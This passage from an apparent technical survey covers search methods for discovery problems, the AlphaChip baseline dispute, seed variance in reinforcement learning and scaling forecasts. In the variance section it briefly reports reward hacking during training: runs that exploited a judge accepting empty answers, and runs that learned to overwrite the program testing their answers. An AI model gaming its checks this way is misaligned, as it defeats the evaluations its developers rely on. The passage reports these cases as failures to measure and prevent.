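$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is its probability before the search, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 9$. A move with $Q = 0.6$, $P = 0.7$ and eight visits scores 0.83. A rival with $Q = 0.4$, $P = 0.3$ and one visit scores 0.85, so the search tries the rival next although its average is lower.

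*Best-of-N* keeps the best of $N$ complete solutions from a fixed model, whose coverage determines how large $N$ must be.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | Cheap evaluations | Almost no starting point leads to a good solution |
| Simulated annealing | Small changes that usually alter the score only a little | It cools too fast and gets stuck, or too slowly and uses up the budget |
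| Evolutionary search | Good candidates whose parts stay useful after a change | The population becomes nearly identical |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Exact rules for the result of each move, and rough values for unfinished work | It overlooks a decisive line of play that it rarely visits |
| Best-of-N | A model that sometimes proposes an excellent solution | The model never proposes one |

All five methods also need an accurate evaluator (the usual name for the verifier in this field), because selecting the highest score also selects for errors that inflate it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) demonstrate this with noisy scores in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared methods that search for "scaffolds", programs that combine several language-model calls, to solve AIME problems. Each method chose its scaffold using three noisy evaluations. The chosen scaffolds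 were less accurate on new problems, where they all did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is best on average over every possible problem. Any two methods that never evaluate the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of evaluations, when averaged over all the ways of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

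For example, suppose three candidates can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. If the first candidate scores 1, four problems remain, and the second candidate scores 1 in exactly two of them, so the first result doesn't help in choosing where to look next.

Two routes that differ by one swap usually have similar lengths, and simulated annealing exploits this. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible score assignments, most of which lack such structure, so some methods can still be better than others at routing or chip design. The theorem implies that any such advantage comes from a match between the method and the structure of the problem, so a win on one kind of problem is weak evidence of how the method will do on a very different kind.

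### How AlphaZero combined search and learning

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network supplied the prior probabilities $P$ and the value estimates for tree search, and the search in turn supplied training targets for the network:

1. In each position, run 800 simulations of tree search.
2. Choose a move according to how often the search visited each one.
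3. After the game, train the network to predict those visit shares and the final result.
4. Play new games with the updated network.

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search visits the first move 320 times and the second 480 times. The new training targets are the moves' shares of the visits, 40% and 60%. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can look further ahead with the same amount of computation.

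A policy gradient with a win-or-lose reward gives every move in a game the same credit. AlphaZero's search gives each position its own target, which is far more informative when the search is better than the network alone. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had an Elo rating in Go of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The method depends on a perfect simulator, which is available for board games but not for most real tasks.

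### Systems that search for discoveries

A proof checker or a timing program can play a similar role in mathematics and engineering. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's evolutionary search over computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. Gemini language models read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, the evaluation function runs the edited programs, and a database stores the results. For many mathematics problems, each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time (for example, 1,000 seconds) to improve on the best construction so far.

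AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from Strassen's 1969 algorithm, was 49. The evaluator rounded the entries of each candidate algorithm to whole or half numbers, so the result is exact. On more than 50 open mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Novikov and colleagues think many of the known constructions were already optimal. Thousands of model samples were enough for a typical search.

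That figure doesn't include the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for formal proofs that the Lean proof checker can verify. After people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking up to three days on a problem. It did not solve the other two, which were in combinatorics. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. AlphaProof had more time than human contestants, who get nine hours over two days.

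A proof checker gives no partial score, so a system working on a hard problem gets no feedback until it finds a complete proof. AlphaProof works around this by having a language model write easier variants of the problem, then training on them before returning to the original.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also keep training the model on the problem it has to solve, but use problems with graded scores. Their system, TTT-Discover, makes two changes to ordinary reward-based training. It starts new attempts from good earlier solutions, which it chooses with a version of the tree-search formula in which $Q$ is the best result so far instead of the average. It also replaces expected reward with

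$$\log \mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{\beta R}\,]$$

where $R$ is the score. As $\beta$ grows, the highest scores count for more. For models A and B above, dividing this quantity by $\beta$ puts it back on the original scale. At $\beta = 5$, A is still ahead by 0.80 to 0.65, but at $\beta = 20$, B leads by 0.88 to 0.80.

Each run drew 512 solutions from the open model gpt-oss-120b at each of 50 steps and cost about $500. The baseline was the best of 25,600 solutions from the same model without training.

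| Task | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul graphics-chip program, H100, in µs (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA graphics-chip program, in µs (lower) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
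| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Cell-data denoising (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set no record on three of its nine tasks: the second autocorrelation inequality, the MLA program, and packing circles into a square, where it equalled the best known results. Some of its records were set by narrow margins. In AtCoder contest 39, it started from a program that would have placed fifth and finished 0.01% ahead of the best human entry. On denoising, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 with the same model and number of samples. A biologist who reviewed the denoising result warned that better scores may not bring new biological insights.

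An experiment on the TriMul task separates the effects of training and reuse:

| Version | Fastest program (µs) |
|---|---|
| Best of 25,600, no training or reuse | 5,352 |
| Ordinary reward-based training, no reuse | 5,329 |
| Training with the new objective, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Reuse, no training | 2,061 |
| Reuse and training for expected reward | 1,986 |
| Reuse and training with the new objective | 1,203 |

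Training alone barely reduced the program's running time, but starting from earlier solutions more than halved it. Adding the new objective to this reuse cut the time by another 42%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the versions on one task and reported only the best program from each, so the small differences could be chance. The large differences are plausible for this problem, since a fast program is often an edited version of a slower one.

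*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a successor, Guidance-TTT, which trains only a small model that proposes high-level changes. This avoids having to train the much larger model that writes the full solutions. In one task, the solution is a C++ program for packing shapes, which the evaluator compiles and runs on test cases.

### Simple methods with the same budget

TTT-Discover reports that plain best-of-N improved on AlphaEvolve's Erdős bound by 0.000018, six times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous record. A new record alone is therefore little evidence that a complicated search helps. The result doesn't show that best-of-N is the better method, because the two used different models.

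Gideoni and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematics problems, testing ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, against two baselines, best-of-N and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method had a $20 budget, models from the same Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice. Best-of-N equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These counts are uncertain because the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem to limit the cost.

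Sequential sampling also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget. But when the task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593, while none of the $20 runs fitted more than 438. Another open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, so the design of an evolutionary search can still matter.

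The way people formulated the problem often mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three $20 methods reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. Researchers who give their own method better hints or a better formulation can therefore credit the search with gains that came from a person's mathematical insight.

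### The dispute over chip placement

The longest argument about baselines is over chip design. Engineers have to place a chip's macros, large blocks such as memory, so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time. In 2021, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could do this in under six hours, with results comparable to or better than those of human experts. Their system, now called AlphaChip, places one macro at a time on a grid. Once all the macros are placed, a conventional program places the small components, and the agent's reward is the negative of a *proxy cost*, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion.

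An earlier version of the paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared the method with simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce, and layouts that engineers had refined over several weeks. Critics argued that the annealing baseline was too weak. An internal Google study in 2022 claimed that well-implemented annealing did better than the method, and an academic group reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

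Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that their method had not been run properly in the 2023 study by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered most of these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a late-2025 revision of their study.

| Objection | 2023 tests | Late-2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training on other chips | None | Google's released pre-trained model |
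| Too little computing power (*Nature*: 512 data-collecting processes, 16 GPUs) | 26 processes, 8 GPUs | 256 processes, 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | 200 iterations | Up to 400, with new attempts if training failed |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 nm and 12 nm | 7 nm designs as well |

They also improved the annealing. Eighty copies ran in parallel, and at nine points the program replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. This lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with their earlier version, while using a quarter as many processor threads.

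Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six and the pre-trained AlphaChip had the lowest in two. Annealing also produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip had better total timing in six. On one large design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and a commercial placement tool used less than 3. The commercial tool produced the shortest wires of any method in eight of the nine combinations.

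Google had pre-trained AlphaChip on its own chips, so the open designs might have put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. But annealing also beat it on the one test design that Google has released. Annealing's proxy cost was 0.750 and AlphaChip's was 0.761, a gap about as large as the variation between random seeds on another design. Annealing's wires were also 14% shorter, which is harder to attribute to chance. AlphaChip's score beat Google's published reference of 0.787, which suggests that the researchers had run it correctly.

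The reward is based on proxy cost, and a method that achieves a lower proxy cost may not produce a better chip. Among 30 good layouts for one design, the rank correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, and for the two timing measures it was below 0.1. Annealing's wins on proxy cost are therefore also limited evidence that it produces better chips.

Google's evidence comes mostly from its own products. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chips. They also report a blind internal test in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, excluding ties. *Nature* investigated the criticisms and in 2024 published an addendum that upheld the paper. Outsiders can't repeat the internal tests, because licences forbid publishing comparisons with the commercial tools and, according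 to Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, the data and code were still not fully available in November 2025.

The deployments are good evidence that AlphaChip is useful, but they don't show that it beats annealing tuned with equal care. On public designs, the evidence favours annealing, mainly because it gets similar or better results with far less computing. It is still unclear whether this also holds for Google's private designs.

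### Neural solvers and classical heuristics

Routing and scheduling problems show a similar pattern. *FrontierCO* (2025) removed the neural networks from two solvers to test what the networks contributed. Both solvers got worse, but even with their networks they were far behind the best classical solvers. The networks had improved fairly weak methods, and it's unclear whether they would improve strong ones.

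Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued in 2023 that modern graph neural networks do worse than simple greedy algorithms at finding large sets of unconnected nodes in a network. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) cites their paper and a published reply to it, so this comparison is also in dispute.

### Choosing a method

1. *Measure the cost of one evaluation.* In a 12-hour run, 80 processor threads can make about 3.5 million evaluations of one second each, but only nine that take 100 hours each. With millions of evaluations, annealing or random restarts are a sensible start. With only a few, each proposal has to be good, which favours a language model or an expert. Scoring the same candidate several times also shows how noisy the evaluator is.
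2. *Check for gradients.* If a small change in the solution changes the score smoothly, start with gradient descent from several random points. If the problem is linear, use a linear-programming solver. TTT-Discover's own programs for the mathematics problems relied on both.
3. *Test whether partial solutions help.* Take ten good candidates, change each one slightly, and compare the results with new random candidates. If the changed ones are clearly better, use annealing or evolutionary search. If the solution consists of a sequence of moves and a program can estimate the value of unfinished work, try tree search. If neither applies, use best-of-N or random restarts.
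4. *Decide whether anyone will reuse the policy.* For a single problem, only the solution matters. For many similar problems, training a policy can pay for itself. If training costs 9,000 processor-hours and cuts the cost of each problem from 1,000 hours to 100, it breaks even after ten problems. It never does if the trained policy costs more per problem than the classical method, as AlphaChip did in the public tests, unless its solutions are enough better to justify the difference.
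5. *Run a tuned classical baseline on the same budget.* Give both methods the same formulation, evaluator, starting solutions and expert hints, and let someone who knows the classical method tune it. Count training, failed runs and tuning as part of the budget, and compare both the final quality and the cost of reaching it. If the learned method doesn't win, use the simpler one.

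## Repeating the run and measuring the spread

If the difference between two methods is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method, the comparison hasn't shown which is better. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) to teach language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy would not rise, they built five more datasets before measuring how much repeated runs differed. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

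Reward-based training has the same sources of variation and adds others, because the policy produces its own training data.

### What differs between two runs

Two runs of one recipe can differ in several ways:

- *Initial weights.* A robot's controller usually starts from random weights. A language model starts from the same base model each time, but many recipes train a small set of added weights, some of which start out random.
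- *Data order.* The seed decides which questions the model meets first.
- *Sampled attempts.* The policy chooses each word at random, so two runs write different answers to the same question.
- *Hardware arithmetic.* Computers round after every operation, so the order of the operations matters. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and a tiny difference can change one sampled word and everything after it.
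- *Timing.* Large systems write answers and update the model at the same time. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, used 768 parallel workers and accepted attempts from policies up to 16 steps old. Which attempts reach a given update depends on how fast each machine happens to be.

Fixing the seed controls the initial weights and the data order, but not rounding or timing, so a second run with the same seed can still produce a different model.

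Rounding can also lower the result of every run, because it can make the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same word. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reduced this mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The pass rate their training curve was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

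### Evaluation noise and training noise

A score can change even when the model doesn't, because the model samples new answers each time someone tests it. If a researcher tests each trained model $m$ times and averages the results, the variance of the reported score is

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is the standard deviation between tests of one model.

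Suppose three runs, tested twice each, score 70 and 72, 64 and 66, and 73 and 75. Each pair differs by 2 points, which gives an evaluation variance of 2. The three averages are 71, 65 and 74, and their variance is 21. Evaluation noise accounts for $2/2 = 1$ of this, so the training variance is about 20. The standard deviations are about 4.5 points for training and 1.4 for evaluation. More training runs would give a more precise estimate of the recipe's average, but testing each model a hundred times would hardly narrow the spread between runs.

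Much of the variation between training runs can also come from the tests, as it did on the small benchmarks in a study by Raoof and colleagues. When they tested one checkpoint twice, most benchmark scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but the score on a benchmark with only 50 tasks differed by about 11. Across three training runs, scores varied by 1.5 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on those with 50 to 127 tasks.

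The error bar beside a benchmark score estimates how much the score would change with a different sample of questions, so it usually doesn't fully cover either source of variation. For the Greek test, that margin was 3.4 points either way, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation from training at about twice that. They always used the same questions and took the model's most probable next word, so the spread between seeds came almost entirely from training.

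### Why early luck compounds

In reward-based training, a lucky success changes the policy that generates the next batch of examples, so it also affects what the model learns from next. This doesn't happen in supervised training, where the next batch is the same whatever the model has learned so far.

At a pass rate of 1%, a visit with 16 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success. If a success raises the pass rate to 2%, the chance on the next visit is 28%, and at 4% it is 48%. A run that succeeds on its first visit soon learns from about half of its visits. But about one run in ten has no success in its first 14 visits and still has a pass rate of 1%.

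A slow run may catch up, but early luck can also permanently settle the result. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles down, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. One urn in five ends with at least 90% of its balls in one colour. If no balls were added, the share of red in 1,000 draws would lie between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases.

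The colours could stand for two valid ways of solving the triangle problem. Both earn a reward of 1, and training reinforces whichever the model samples. The first draw changes the share of red from a half to a third or two thirds, while the hundredth draw changes it by less than one percentage point. Two runs can therefore reach the same pass rate with different methods, and those methods may give different answers in new situations.

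If one method gets a higher reward than the other, training counteracts this luck as long as the policy still samples both. Once the policy samples only one method, training can no longer move it away from that method.

### From two groups of five to the interquartile mean

Researchers who trained simulated robots and game players documented the problem years before language models became the field's main subject. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the result shows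 that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how the spread between runs affects published comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The estimates varied so much that some conclusions based on a single average or median score did not hold up. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and using the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

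Suppose eight runs score 12, 55, 58, 60, 61, 62, 64 and 70. The interquartile mean leaves out 12, 55, 64 and 70:

$$\frac{58+60+61+62}{4} = 60.25$$

The one bad run pulls the ordinary mean down by several points, to 55.25. The median, 60.5, is also little affected by the bad run, but it uses only the two middle scores.

A *bootstrap interval* estimates how much such a summary would change with a new set of runs:

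1. Draw eight scores at random from the eight, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

Here the interval runs from about 46 to 64. The lower end is so low because some of the new sets contain the score of 12 three or more times. When there are several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues draw the new runs separately within each task, then pool the scores from all tasks before trimming. A bootstrap can't reveal failures that are missing from the original runs, so an interval from three good runs may be far too narrow.

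Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how fast confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added in *CRAX*, a set of safety tests for simulated robots. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team chose ten. Standard theory for normally distributed scores predicts this pattern. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, a typical 95% confidence interval for their mean extends about 12 points each way with three runs, 6 with five, 3.6 with ten and 2.3 with twenty.

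### Repeated runs of language models

Few teams repeat the training of a large model, and the available results range from close agreement to complete failure.

Raoof and colleagues' OpenThoughts-Agent project trains models to complete programming and other computer tasks by issuing commands. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights three times from the same checkpoint. The runs differed in the step at which the researchers exported the model and, in one case, in the learning rate. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks not used during development. Reward-based training had added about 5 points on the main benchmarks, much more than the 1.6-point spread between runs.

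The same team compared eight sources of training tasks, with one run for each. The best source averaged 21.7% and the next best 17.4%. Five others scored between 15.1% and 16.2%, and the last scored 14.1%. If repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best source's lead is probably real, but the order of the middle five could easily change if the comparison were repeated.

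However, three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the measured value to six times the measured value. For the main benchmarks, where the measured standard deviation is 0.8 points, the interval is about 0.4 to 5 points.

Khatri and colleagues also trained three runs of their recipe, ScaleRL. They fit a curve to each run's pass rate and compared the ceilings the curves approach. From the three runs, they estimated a margin of error of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, for a ceiling. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.61 is well outside this margin. Evaluation noise contributes little, since each pass rate on a curve comes from 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions. Sampling different answers to the same questions would typically change that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

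Behaviour can vary more than these averages suggest. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They tested whether the model's decisions depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off halfway in one test and replacing it with neutral filler in another. The "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that changed with filler minus the share that changed when half the reasoning remained. A positive gap suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered.

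| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| Correct decisions, plus a bonus for dependence on reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

All six gaps were statistically significant across the test questions, including the negative one. Someone who trained only the second seed of each kind would conclude that the bonus greatly increased dependence, while with only the third seeds it would seem to reduce it. The two averages are 0.029 and 0.084, and their difference is about equal to its standard error. Hundreds of test questions can establish how one trained model behaves, but as Mendi and Bent argue, the sample size for comparing rewards is the number of training runs.

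Results varied most across seeds in the MATH experiment with a model judge, where five of the ten runs collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that most of these collapses were complete within about 170 steps.

| Repeated training | Runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues, near-copies of one run | 3 | 1.6 to 2.0 points |
| Khatri and colleagues, fitted ceiling | 3 | Margin of 2 points |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, supervised training | 3 | 7.7 points |
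| Mendi and Bent, accuracy reward | 3 | Dependence gap changes sign |
| Model judge, in the survey by Gupta and Joshi | 10 | Half collapse |

Part of the difference comes from the verifier. The judge accepted empty answers, so training could have two very different outcomes, depending on whether a run happened to find the exploit early. A verifier without an exploitable error prevents this kind of collapse, although other kinds remain possible.

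Selection also makes some results look steadier. Khatri and colleagues first tried design choices in shorter runs, because some became unstable later, and gave longer training only to those that proved stable. Their margin therefore describes a recipe already selected for stability. In the main run by Raoof and colleagues, the reward peaked at about 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13, as the model wrote longer and longer reasoning and ran out of time on about 80% of its tasks. They released a checkpoint from before the collapse. Their spread of 2 points therefore applies to checkpoints chosen before a collapse and can't be used to estimate how often the full run would collapse.

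The spread also depends on what is measured. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three OpenThoughts-Agent runs scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%, although their averages over three benchmarks were only 2 points apart. A trait can also be more stable than accuracy. In the Greek experiment, all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, even though one scored 7.5 points below the first. That model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

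### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the spread between them and on the size of the gain that someone wants to detect. If each of two recipes gets $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The usual 5% test calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 times this amount. A real gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance makes the measured gain too small as often as too large. To pass 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), the real gain $\Delta$ must be larger by another 0.84 standard deviations:

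$$\Delta = (1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Verma's example uses a standard deviation of 5 points. That value comes from one practitioner's runs on one or a few graphics processors, so other teams need to estimate their own. The last column shows how much a smaller spread would help.

| Gain to detect | Runs per recipe, $\sigma = 5$ | Runs per recipe, $\sigma = 2$ |
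|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. When researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, the 16 becomes 17, and the smallest numbers in the table are too low.

Given their standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They could not do that many runs in either case. At the largest scale, even 16 runs per recipe would take too much compute. The longer test runs by Khatri and colleagues took 16,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Sixteen such runs for each of two recipes would take 512,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 400,000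 that their whole study used.

Teams that can do only a few runs can still look for large effects. But they can't treat a non-significant result as evidence that two recipes are equally good, because with this much spread, a test with three runs per recipe would miss most gains large enough to matter in practice.

### Runs that succeed or collapse

The average score over repeated runs can be far from the score of any single run. Suppose recipe A reaches 70% in half its runs and 0% in the other half, while recipe B always reaches 40%. Recipe B has the higher average, 40% to 35%. A team that can train only once may prefer B, but a team that can train four models with A and keep the best has a $1-0.5^4 \approx 94\%$ chance of getting one that scores 70%.

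This depends on recognising failed runs. A collapsed run would get a high training reward from the judge that accepted empty answers, so the team needs a trusted test to choose between models.

The interquartile mean can completely hide a collapse. In the earlier example, it discarded the run that scored 12, and the resulting 60.25 fairly describes a typical run but doesn't show that one run in eight failed. For recipes that sometimes collapse, it is better to define failure before training (for example, as a final score below the base model's), then report the share of runs that failed alongside the scores of the successful ones.

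A failure rate needs many runs to measure. If the true rate is $q$, ten runs all succeed with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$$

After ten successes in a row, a recipe could still fail about a quarter of the time (the 95% upper bound). It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that bound below 5%. Five collapses in ten runs are compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere between 19% and 81%. Gupta and Joshi also list an experiment in which the model could overwrite the program that tested its answers. When training used rewards alone, 2 of 8 runs learned to do this. If the true rate were 25%, someone who trained only three models that way would have a 42% chance of seeing no sign of it.

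Comparing two failure rates takes even more runs. With the same 5% test and 80% power, detecting a drop in the collapse rate from 50% to 10% takes about 20 runs per recipe, and detecting a drop from 20% to 10% takes about 200. When the cause is visible, as when the verifier accepts empty answers, fixing the verifier and checking that it rejects them takes far less compute than measuring the improvement by repeated training.

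### When only one large run is affordable

A team with the budget for one large run can first repeat the recipe at a smaller scale. Ten small runs, each at 2% of the large run's cost, would add a fifth to the budget. The small runs should use the same verifier and the same kind of questions as the large run, so that the same exploits can appear. In the experiment with the model judge, ten runs of about 200 steps would have been enough to see the problem. Short runs would have missed the collapse in OpenThoughts-Agent, which came late in a run of about 46 hours, so at least some of the small runs need to continue for as many steps as the large one.

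The spread across small runs may not carry over to the large model. A larger model may find rewarded answers more reliably, so luck matters less, but it may also find an exploit that never appeared in the small runs. Small runs are therefore more useful for finding kinds of failure than for estimating the uncertainty in the large run's score.

With saved checkpoints, a team loses less work when a run fails late. Raoof and colleagues saved their model every five steps in a 48-step run, which let them go back to a version from before the collapse. A team can also repeat part of a run by training from a checkpoint in the middle with several new seeds. These repeats share the same early training, so they show how much the later part varies but understate the spread between complete runs. Alongside each checkpoint, the log should record the seed, the software versions, answer lengths, the share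 of useful groups and the number of attempts that ran out of time.

The published claim has to match what the team repeated. One run with a careful evaluation can support a statement such as "this model solves 62% of the test questions, give or take 2 points". It can't show that the recipe would produce 62% again, or that a new update rule caused a gain of 3 points over another single run. If the team trained several models and released the best, it should report them all. When runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three scores about 4 points above the recipe's average, and the best of ten nearly 8.

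## Training large language models on verifiable rewards

Developers have long forecast the results of pretraining by fitting a curve to runs that use less compute and extending it. A team that can afford only one large run can then estimate its result before paying for all of it. Khatri and colleagues tested whether this method also works for reward-based training. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that learned to solve mathematics problems.

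### A curve for forecasting a run

They describe a run with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The run makes half of its total gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper.

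Suppose a run starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 2.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.362 |
| 2,000 | 0.455 |
| 4,000 | 0.548 |
| 8,000 | 0.592 |
| 16,000 | 0.605 |

The last doubling uses 8,000 GPU-hours and adds 1.3 points. With an exponent of 2, each further doubling cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter.

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rates from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, when the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line. They then trained to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the measured pass rates stayed close to the forecast. The run levelled off near 0.65. The S-shaped curve had put the ceiling at 0.645, while a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put it at 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

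This forecast was fairly easy, though, because by the fitted values the run had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. If the run started near 0.30, the second half added less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error between repeated runs. The smaller forecasts, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, also began after about 90% of the gain. The large run is therefore good evidence that a careful recipe can stay stable for 7,400 steps, but weaker evidence that the early part of a run predicts its maximum performance.

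### Why recipes have different ceilings

ScaleRL, the recipe behind these runs, combines methods that others had published. It samples and trains at the same time, averages the loss over each prompt, and skips groups in which every answer gets the same reward. It also drops any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to ScaleRL and to four recipes based on published ones, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL's curve had the highest ceiling, at 0.61.

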